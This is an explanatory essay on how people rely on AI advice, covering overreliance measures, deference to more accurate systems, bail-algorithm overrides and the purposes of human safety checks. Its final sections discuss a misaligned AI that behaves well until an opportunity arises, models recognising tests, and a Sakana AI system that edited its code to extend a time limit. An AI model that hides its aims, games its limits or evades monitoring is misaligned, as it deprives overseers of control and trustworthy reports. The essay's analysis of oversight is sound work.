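The person who accepts a random 73% follows the AI as often as the ideal reasoner does, but gets fewer answers right than someone who always follows it. Following the AI at the right rate therefore doesn't help without some ability to choose which cases to follow it on. The person who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, but this isn't a sign of skill, because they never have to choose.

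These figures hold only if an ideal reasoner could always tell who was right. If the only clue is whether the scan is blurred, *R* falls to 930, and always following the AI loses 30 correct answers instead of 60. If there are no clues, *R* is 900 and always following the AI loses none. (The percentages are then undefined, because the divisor is zero.) The person's RSR is 0% in all three situations, so it can't show whether their policy was bad.

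Researchers rarely know how much an ideal reasoner could have worked out, so Guo and colleagues estimate *R* in two ways. The high estimate treats each case in the data as unique, which in effect gives the ideal reasoner the answer. The low estimate groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group. They report results from the high estimate and say the low one supported the same conclusions.

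They used the framework to reanalyze three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people followed it too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Reminding people of the AI's overall accuracy would therefore have helped less than teaching them to recognize where it was likely to fail.

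In the second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from also considering their answers. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

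The framework measures the two losses but doesn't identify their causes. Discrimination loss could come from misjudging the AI, from misjudging oneself, or from signal dependence neglect, in which a person counts evidence twice because the AI has used it too. The framework also assumes that people choose one of two answers, so it would have to be changed for tasks like the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists could give any probability.

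### Both faults in the same people

*AI, Take the Wheel* measured both faults in nine teams of experienced trivia players. For each part of a question, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI answer picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When a team's first answer was wrong and right advice was available, the team failed to use it 3.9% of the time. When its first answer was right, the AIs misled it 1.7% of the time.

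Those rates are much lower than the dermatology physicians' (about 35% for each fault), but they include many easy decisions. In most of the cases counted for missed opportunities, the team was unsure of its first answer, and it then failed to take correct advice only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% when it was confident. Similarly, at least one AI agreed with the team's correct answer in 604 of the 666 cases behind the 1.7% figure. In the other 62, neither agreed, and the AIs misled the team 12.9% of the time.

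The rate was highest when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of those cases, though there were only 31. All of these rates are approximate, because the published totals for the two faults add up to 1,664 cases, but the teams made only 1,440 decisions.

Measuring both faults also revealed differences between teams that a single score for reliance would have hidden. Some strong teams relied on the AI too little and some weak ones too much, while teams of middling skill had the best balance. But Schemmer and colleagues' two measures still leave out some of the benefit of working together. In 5.5% of cases, teams reached the right answer when neither they nor the AIs had it at first, and the measures do not count these cases.

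The same measures can compare how people respond to two AIs. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people used an AI screening tool to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person used two versions, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases. The balanced version helped them improve over time, while the unbalanced one made it harder to learn when to rely on the AI. An AI's pattern of errors can therefore affect both aversion and overreliance, so neither is a fixed trait of the person.

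### Without an answer key

All of these measures require the right answers. Without those answers, researchers can count only how often people and the AI disagree and what people then do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures that need no answer key. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people change to the AI's answer, calculated here as a share of the initial disagreements.

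Suppose a hospital knows that a radiologist took the AI's answer in 160 of 220 disagreements, a switch fraction of 73%. That fraction would be the same whether the radiologist chose perfectly and got 960 answers right or, at the other extreme, accepted all 60 pieces of wrong advice, rejected 60 pieces of right advice, and got 840 right.

With two possible answers, either the person or the AI must be wrong whenever they disagree, so 220 disagreements mean at least 220 errors between them. But the number of disagreements is the same whether the person or the AI made most of those errors.

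Some uses of AI may never have a right answer to check against. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* gives the examples of life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments. A language model's answer can also be partly right, so a person who accepts half of it may have relied on it well or badly, depending on which half. In other fields the right answer exists but is hard to get, and there are three partial remedies.

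**Waiting for outcomes.** A lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. Similarly, the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model learned nothing about patients who had no biopsy. The decision can also change the outcome. If a hospital acts on a correct warning of infection and prevents the infection, the warning may look like a false alarm. A single outcome also depends partly on luck, as with the two identical loan applications.

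A hospital could mix cases with known answers into a radiologist's work, but few of them would test for underreliance or overreliance. At the rates in the invented table, 100 solved cases would include on average 16 in which only the AI was right and 6 in which only the radiologist was. If the radiologist's true RSR were 50%, a score based on those 6 cases would have about a 22% chance of being 17% or less, or 83% or more. Solved cases may also be easier than unsolved ones, and the AI may have seen them in training.

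**Asking a panel of experts.** To calculate RAIR and RSR, a panel needs to judge only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, which in the invented table means 220 cases instead of 1,000. This leaves the 40 shared errors undetected. The panel should not know which answer came from the AI. It may also share the habits of the people it is judging. In the chest X-ray experiment, whether the AI beat most of the radiologists depended on who set the standard.

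A panel's own errors matter more as the AI improves. Suppose the panel is wrong in 5% of disagreements. It would wrongly credit the person in 8 of the 160 cases where only the AI was right, and correctly credit them in 57 of the 60 where only the person was right. Someone who always chose the right answer would then seem to have given up a right answer in 8 of the 65 cases credited to the person, or 12%. If a better AI were right in 200 of the 220 disagreements, the same calculation would give 10 of 29 cases, or 34%. The panel would report serious overreliance in a person who had made no mistakes. This is a realistic worry, since some of the official answers in the fact-checking experiment were faulty.

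Researchers can also measure people's policy directly, before anyone knows how a case will turn out. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

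If the tool kept succeeding at the rates people had seen, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids fell by 6 cents when the value fell by 20, and people undervalued the most reliable version by the largest amount. They may have had good reason to bid low, because they had to write the instructions themselves and could have doubted that they could do it well. Researchers can use bids like these to measure how much people are prepared to rely on a tool without marking the new diagrams. To judge whether the bids are too high or too low, though, they still need to know how often the tool succeeds.

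## Whether the more accurate party should always be followed

If people should be judged by their policy, the simplest policy to recommend is to always follow the more accurate AI. Under this policy, called deference, a person adopts the AI's answer because of its record, whatever they themselves think of the case.

The argument for deference has four premises:

1. The AI is more accurate than the person on cases of this kind.
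2. Its record carries over to the present case.
3. The person has no further information about the case, or can't tell when that information matters.
4. All errors cost about the same.

If all four premises are true, the person should adopt the AI's answer every time, because rejecting it would mean choosing an answer that is less likely to be right, for no benefit. The premise that all errors are equally bad often fails in dangerous work, where one kind of error is much worse than another. But the other three are also open to doubt, even for someone who only wants to maximize the number of right answers.

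### What a record of accuracy proves

Meehl's comparisons between clinicians and formulas are the oldest evidence for the premise that the algorithm is more accurate than the person. Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the formulas' success was almost inevitable because Meehl considered only questions with a few possible outcomes, assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same data, and scored both on average accuracy.

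Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them would succeed on parole. A formula that predicts success for everyone gets 70 right. A psychiatrist who knows only what is in the records might predict that 30 will fail, but has no way to tell which 30. On average, this psychiatrist gets 58 right (49 of the 70 predicted successes and 9 of the 30 predicted failures). To beat the formula, the psychiatrist needs information that isn't in the records.

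Recht calls this a rigged game because choosing to score by averages determines which method will win. That is fair, but it doesn't give the psychiatrist a reason to reject the formula, because the odds matter even in a single case, as they did with Grove and Meehl's revolvers. The stronger objection is that the result covers only some kinds of work. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and possibly for observing patients and recording their observations. Language models can now read medical records and answer open-ended questions, so they may outperform clinicians there too, but showing this would require tests of those models, not Meehl's tally.

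The premise that the AI's record carries over to the case at hand is weaker because of the reference class problem. For a blurred scan, the relevant record is the AI's accuracy on blurred scans, which may not have been measured.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers debated whether to defer to human experts before they asked the same question about AI. Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Suppose a patient thinks a rash is an allergy and a dermatologist diagnoses an infection. According to preemptionism, the patient should give their own reasons no weight. The main support for this view is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski shares with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: if an authority is right more often than you are, mixing its judgments with yours risks making you right less often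 than simply adopting them would.

The rival total-evidence view is that the verdict is a strong reason to be added to one's own. The two views recommend the same answer when a person knows nothing except that the AI has the better record. They can come apart when there is more evidence. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and two doctors are each right 80% of the time, and that all three make errors independently. If both doctors disagree with the AI, there are two possibilities:

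- The AI is right and both doctors are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6% of all cases.
- The AI is wrong and both doctors are right, which happens in 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4% of all cases.

The doctors are therefore right in 64% of such disagreements. If each doctor deferred to the AI because it has the better record, the group would be right in 90% of cases, compared with 92.8% under a majority vote.

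The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that found a similar benefit in over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors. But a person who combines the evidence in their head may not get this benefit. In the chest X-ray experiment, the benefit appeared when a formula combined the evidence but not when the radiologists did.

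*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to AI systems that are much better placed than their users to find the truth in some field. Lange argues that the usual objections to preemptionism are even stronger for such systems. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and users impressed by an AI's record may wrongly assume that it has. People may also find it hard to notice that an AI has become unreliable, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. A doctor who sets aside their own reasons and adopts an opaque system's verdict gains no new reasons.

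Lange therefore takes the total-evidence view and proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the field in which the AI has been validated.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
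- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. When none of the conditions applies, the user adopts the AI's answer. A preemptionist could also accept the conditions about domain and reliability, since both concern whether the AI is an authority on the question. A preemptionist would mainly disagree with the condition about novel evidence. The condition about conflicting authority may be too narrow. In the example with two doctors, neither is as reliable as the AI, but when both disagree with it, they are probably right.

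The most serious reply to Lange is that people apply such conditions badly. A user can recognize novel evidence only by knowing what the AI has already taken into account. Lange worries that users will assume it has taken everything into account, but the radiologists who double counted seem to have made the opposite mistake. The condition is also easy to abuse, since someone who dislikes an AI's answer can nearly always think of a fact the AI left out.

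Lange also argues that the total-evidence view would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to keep thinking through cases. That is a good reason for a doctor to form an opinion but not to act on it, since the doctor could work through every case for practice and still adopt the AI's answer.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of novel evidence. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so a person who knows about the injury should override it and predict that Glotz will stay home. The clinical history in the chest X-ray experiment was also novel evidence, because the AI used only the image.

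Most extra information is much weaker than a broken leg. The odds that Glotz will go are 9 to 1, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when Glotz stays home as on Fridays when Glotz goes. Suppose Glotz looks tired on half of the Fridays spent at home and a fifth of those spent at the movies, which makes tiredness 2.5 times as common on the Fridays at home. Tiredness is evidence that the table lacks, but it only lowers the odds to 3.6 to 1. There is still a 78% chance that Glotz will go, so a person who overrides the table whenever Glotz looks tired will usually be wrong.

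Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice unusual facts that a formula misses. But, as Recht explains, Meehl insisted on scoring their exceptions like everything else, by counting how often they were right.

### How selective overrides must be

The invented table of 1,000 cases shows how good a person's exceptions have to be. Following the AI every time gives 900 right answers. Now let the person override it in some of the 220 disagreements:

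- *s* is the share of the 60 cases in which only the person is right that they override. Each of these overrides gains a right answer.
- *f* is the share of the 160 cases in which only the AI is right that they override. Each of these overrides loses one.

The number of right answers is then 900 + 60*s* − 160*f*. Overriding beats deference only if 60*s* is larger than 160*f*, which means whatever makes the person override must be more than about 2.7 times (160/60) as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Someone who overrides at random has a ratio *s*/*f* of 1, which is too low.

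Some ability to spot the AI's errors is therefore not enough. The dermatology physicians who worked with CORA kept their own answer in 65% of the cases where only they were right and in 36% of those where only CORA was right. That ratio of 1.8 was below the threshold in their data of 171/48, or about 3.6, so they would have done better by deferring. The radiologist who overrides the AI only on blurred scans does much better, with rates of 67% and 6% and a ratio of almost 11.

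The threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. Suppose the AI becomes 99% accurate, making a tenth as many errors as before, while the person stays 80% accurate.

| | AI right in 90% of cases | AI right in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 794 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 196 |
| Only the person right | 60 | 6 |
| Neither right | 40 | 4 |
| **Ratio that overrides must exceed** | **2.7** | **33** |
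| Right answers with deference | 900 | 990 |
| Right answers with overrides at the blurred-scan rates | 930 | 982 |

In the bottom row, the person is equally good at telling the AI's errors from its right answers in both columns. This skill adds 30 right answers with the older AI, but with the newer one the person corrects 4 errors and rejects about 12 right answers. Even someone who caught all six remaining errors would lose more right answers than they gained if they rejected more than 3% of the right advice in the other disagreements.

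A vague feeling that the AI is wrong is unlikely to be 33 times as common when it really is. But some facts easily meet this standard. If an AI reports a tumor in a kidney that surgeons removed years ago, the doctor should reject the report, however good the AI's record. (The threshold also falls if the errors that overriding prevents are worse than those it causes. If they are ten times as costly, a ratio of 3.3 is enough.)

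### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether defendants would go free or stay in jail before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw information that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted.

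Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. Their decisions are easier to evaluate than most because their legal duty was narrow. They had to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests before trial.

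Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved. A judge may also override the algorithm because they prefer to release more or fewer people, not because they disagree about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

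To make this estimate, they relied on the court's schedule, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. By extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, the researchers could estimate the misconduct rate for everyone below that score, including people some judges would have detained.

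They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the data are consistent with anything from about 41% to 97%.

The algorithm did only slightly better than releasing everyone would have. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 13.8% of the defendants it recommended for release would have committed misconduct, compared with 14.7% of all defendants. Among the defendants the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%, which is higher than if the judges had released everyone.

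The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

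These judges saw reasons to make exceptions where there were none. Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires, and Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

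Some judges overrode the algorithm successfully, so the bail results count against a rule that forbids all overrides. Judges' performance was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after an adjustment for noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the good ones. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict skill, and former police officers were less likely to be among the more skilled judges. A judge who knows only these results should expect to do better by following the algorithm, even when they have strong intuitions about a defendant.

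### Whether people with an AI beat the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether this pattern is general by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

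Overall, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second figure combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46 compared with people alone). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). People in those experiments still did much better with the AI than without it (*g* = 0.74), but on average they would have done even better by deferring to it.

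One set of experiments illustrates the difference. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why the participants improved on the AI's answers about birds but not about reviews, where their own accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is a hypothesis.

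The size of the loss varied greatly between experiments and may depend on when they took place. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss compared with the better party when they included only studies from 2022 and 2023. This subset, too, mixes experiments in which the AI was better with those in which people were. The losses came mainly from decisions between fixed options. In tasks such as writing text or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than the better party alone (*g* = 0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant.

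A newer analysis by the same researchers covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better party alone (*g* = −0.35). But the second figure combines cases where the AI was better with cases where people were. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so less than a tenth of the data can be used to test deference. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

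Results in medicine are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. Clinicians generally did better with AI, but together they outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. One group made their own assessments first and the other saw the AI's first, and then both read a synthesis of the two. The groups scored 82% and 85% respectively, compared with 75% using traditional resources and 90% for the AI alone. The differences between the AI and the assisted clinicians were not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that the clinicians made the AI's results worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them.

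### When the person can change the AI's answer

In most of these experiments, the AI's answer is fixed before the person sees it, and the argument for deference depends on the same assumption. But in a conversation, the person can point out a missing fact or question a step, and the AI may then give a better answer than it would have given alone.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), people who could talk with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, even though GPT-4o was more accurate than people working alone (71% versus 55.5%). The study analyzed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. People with access to GPT-4o also improved on questions that it could not solve by itself, so they can't have been merely copying its answers.

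Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. These people gained when the AI was right, but they did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible from always choosing the better answer.

Conversation is not always safer. With GPT-4o, people changed from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions, but from right to wrong on 8.6%. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students often gave up right answers after talking with a model that argued for wrong ones. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of Riedl and Weidmann's questions, which left a lot of room for improvement. A person working with an AI that is right 99% of the time could add very little, however well they worked together.

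Still, discussing a possible broken leg with the AI is better than simply overriding it. Lange suggests that users who have reasons the AI may have missed can give it those reasons and ask for a new assessment. If a doctor tells the AI that the patient has only one kidney and it withdraws its finding, the disagreement is over. If it keeps its answer, the AI no longer lacks the information, so they disagree only about how much the information matters, and the AI's record is a reason to defer to it on that. This works only if the AI really reassesses the case, because a system that agrees with whatever its user suggests would change its answer even when the supposed exception wasn't real.

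## What a human safety check is for

Deferring to an AI is a way to get the most right answers on cases like those in its record. But a hospital or court may want a person to check the AI for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A safety check is a step that can detect or stop an AI failure before it does harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this. A person can take over when the AI fails, spot and override its bad outputs, or work with it so well that together they do better than either alone.

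Experiments that compare a person working with an AI to the AI alone test only the most demanding purpose of a human check. People usually fail that test when the AI is more accurate than they are, but they might still notice if the AI broke down.

Organizations ask people to check AI for at least five purposes, and high average accuracy affects them differently.

| Purpose of the check | Effect of high average accuracy |
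|---|---|
| Catching ordinary errors | Weakens the case for a check |
| Noticing that the AI has broken or met unfamiliar conditions | Little or none |
| Stopping rare, grave harm | Weakens the case only if grave errors also become rarer |
| Guarding against an AI whose aims differ from its users' | Little or none, and greater ability can increase the danger |
| Keeping someone answerable | None |

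The argument for deferring to the AI is strongest for ordinary errors. When the AI in the invented table improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, the cases in which only the person is right fall from 60 in a thousand to 6. If the human check were only for catching ordinary errors, a good enough AI would make it pointless.

### How a less accurate person can detect a breakdown

An AI's accuracy record shows how well it performed under the conditions in which it was tested. Those conditions change when a hospital buys a new scanner, treats a different mix of patients or installs an update that scrambles the AI's inputs. People can't detect these changes from the record, even if it is excellent.

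A person who is less accurate than the AI can still reveal a breakdown in the AI if someone counts how often the two disagree. In the invented table, the person is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900, and they disagree in 220. Suppose the person records every answer before seeing the AI's, so the AI can't influence it. Then suppose the AI breaks down, so that its accuracy falls to 60% and its errors are independent of the person's. It is now wrong in 320 of the 800 cases the person gets right, and right in 120 of the 200 the person gets wrong. Disagreements double to 440, and anyone can count them without knowing the right answer to a single case.

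In 100 cases, the hospital would normally see about 22 disagreements, but after the breakdown it would see about 44. If it investigated whenever it counted 33 or more, it would have about a 99% chance of catching the breakdown and about a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing was wrong.

A person who always defers to the AI will disagree with it no more often after it breaks down than before. A hospital would have to learn about the problem some other way, perhaps from injured patients.

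This method requires some competence. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, the disagreement rate changes as follows:

Rise in disagreement rate = (2*p* − 1) × fall in the AI's accuracy

Here *p* is the person's accuracy. If the person is right 80% of the time, a 30-point fall in the AI's accuracy raises disagreement by 18 points, from 26% to 44%. (The invented table starts at 22% because the person and the AI share more mistakes there than they would by chance.) If the person is right only 60% of the time, the same fall raises disagreement by just 6 points, and the hospital would need about ten times as many cases to be equally sure of the fall. If the person is guessing, disagreement stays at 50% however accurate the AI is.

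The formula does not include the AI's usual accuracy, so the person can be much less accurate than the AI and still serve as a safety check. If the AI were normally 99% accurate, there would usually be about 200 disagreements, and a fall to 60% accuracy would still raise that number to 440.

For a human check to work, the independence of the person's errors from the AI's matters as much as the person's competence. Suppose a faulty scanner blurs the difficult images, and the AI now errs in 400 cases, including all 200 that the person gets wrong. They disagree only in the other 200, which is fewer disagreements than usual, even though the AI is making four times as many errors. A person who sees the AI's answer first can also hide a breakdown by adopting the AI's mistakes.

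Even with good independent readings, the hospital can't tell from the number of disagreements whether the AI or the person has got worse. It will also miss small failures. If the AI's accuracy slips from 99% to 98%, disagreements rise by only about 6 in 1,000, which is well within ordinary variation. A serious failure that affects one rare type of patient could be just as hard to see in the total.

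### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how professionals respond when an algorithm goes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the decisions of hotline workers in Allegheny County, who choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20 for risk. It labeled some high-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The fault, discovered later, made the tool treat some facts about families as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

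The researchers recalculated the scores and analyzed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The workers used the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71%. But they did not follow it blindly, since they investigated 66% of all reports with the label and 57% of those given it by mistake.

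Workers were better at resisting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes suggest that these were good decisions, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

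The workers could serve as a safety check because they had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty score and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They could hear the caller and look up the correct facts in the county's records. Still, they seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. To discover it, someone would probably have had to look for a pattern across many cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. But they might also have trusted that display and stopped consulting the original records.

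This evidence is limited because most of the scores were right or nearly right, and the corrected score is itself only a prediction. Workers also had legitimate reasons to depart from a correct score, such as what the caller had told them. It's unclear whether people who start the job after the tool is introduced would do as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills and critical thinking that oversight depends on. If so, a check like the one in Allegheny County may work best when the AI is new and weaken as experienced staff leave.

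### When one error costs far more than another

With an AI that is 99% accurate, overrides raise the number of right answers only if people override about 33 times as often when only they are right as when only the AI is right. This threshold assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A person doing a safety check can often pause instead, which is less risky than overriding. For example, a nurse who doubts a computer's drug dose can hold it until a pharmacist has checked it.

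Suppose that catching an error saves 100 times what a needless pause costs. As before, only the person is right in 6 of 1,000 cases and only the AI is right in 196. If the person pauses in a share *s* of the 6 and a share *f* of the 196, pausing is worthwhile when:

100 × 6*s* > 196*f*

The ratio *s*/*f* therefore has to exceed only about 0.33, instead of 33. Even someone who paused at random in these disagreements would have a ratio of 1. The best policy is to pause in all 202 of them, which saves 600 times the cost of one pause and wastes 196 pauses. (This assumes that a second look always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the savings are 300, and pausing is still worthwhile.)

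The person's answer is useful here because it shows which cases to check. Pausing in all 1,000 cases would catch at most 10 errors, saving 1,000 at a cost of 990, so it would barely be worthwhile. A person who is wrong in 200 cases can therefore still make a 99% accurate AI much safer, provided they form their own opinion and a disagreement leads to a second look instead of an automatic override.

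The result depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake is assumed to do. A needless investigation can harm a family, and a delay in an emergency can kill a patient. If a needless pause did as much harm as a missed error, the threshold would return to 33.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure how bad an AI's errors are. Suppose one AI is 99% accurate and a tenth of its errors are grave, while another is 98% accurate and a hundredth of its errors are grave. The first makes one grave error in 1,000 cases and the second one in 5,000. An organization that worries mainly about grave errors should prefer the less accurate AI.

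Some errors have to be caught before the AI acts. Mitchell and colleagues discuss AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and may delete files, publish private data or transfer money without permission. A review afterward may come too late. Many agents ask for approval as they work, but users who see too many requests stop reading them closely. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would reduce the number of requests, though someone would first have to identify those actions correctly.

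### An AI with different aims

A broken AI fails by accident, whereas a misaligned AI has aims that its developers or users didn't intend. It might behave well, and build an excellent record of accuracy, until it had an opportunity to pursue those aims. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of being misaligned in this way, and would answer test questions equally well either way. After 10,000 right answers, the chance is still 1%, because both kinds of AI would have given them. Good results are still evidence against cruder forms of misalignment that would also show up in everyday work.

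The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore relies on other arguments. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

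METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly brief and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change METR's conclusions. Still, reviewers who have only a company's own account can look for gaps in its argument but can't check the underlying evidence.

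Anthropic's claim about covert abilities complicates the argument from accuracy. If the case for an AI's safety rests partly on the limits of its abilities, greater ability is a reason to check it more, even though a more capable AI makes fewer ordinary errors. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Counting disagreements would do little to catch an AI that behaved well until a rare opportunity arose, because disagreements would not rise beforehand. Reading its final answers might not help either. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. This doesn't show that the system had hidden aims, but a reviewer who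 saw only the scientific results could have missed the attempt.

To guard against misalignment, people need to control what an AI can do as well as review its answers. Anthropic's safeguards include automated monitoring, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. A person can also deny an AI access to a bank account or a power station, even if the AI is better at banking or engineering.

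### Someone to answer for the decision

If a court jails someone by mistake, that person is owed an explanation and a remedy, whether the court makes such mistakes in 10% of cases or 1%. Someone has to be able to provide both, however accurate the AI is.

Making a person responsible for a decision doesn't by itself make them an effective check on it. Passi and Singh warn that the users of AI agents can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures they could not have prevented, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. They argue that effective oversight requires the person to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Without the first two, the person may have a pause button but not know when to press it.

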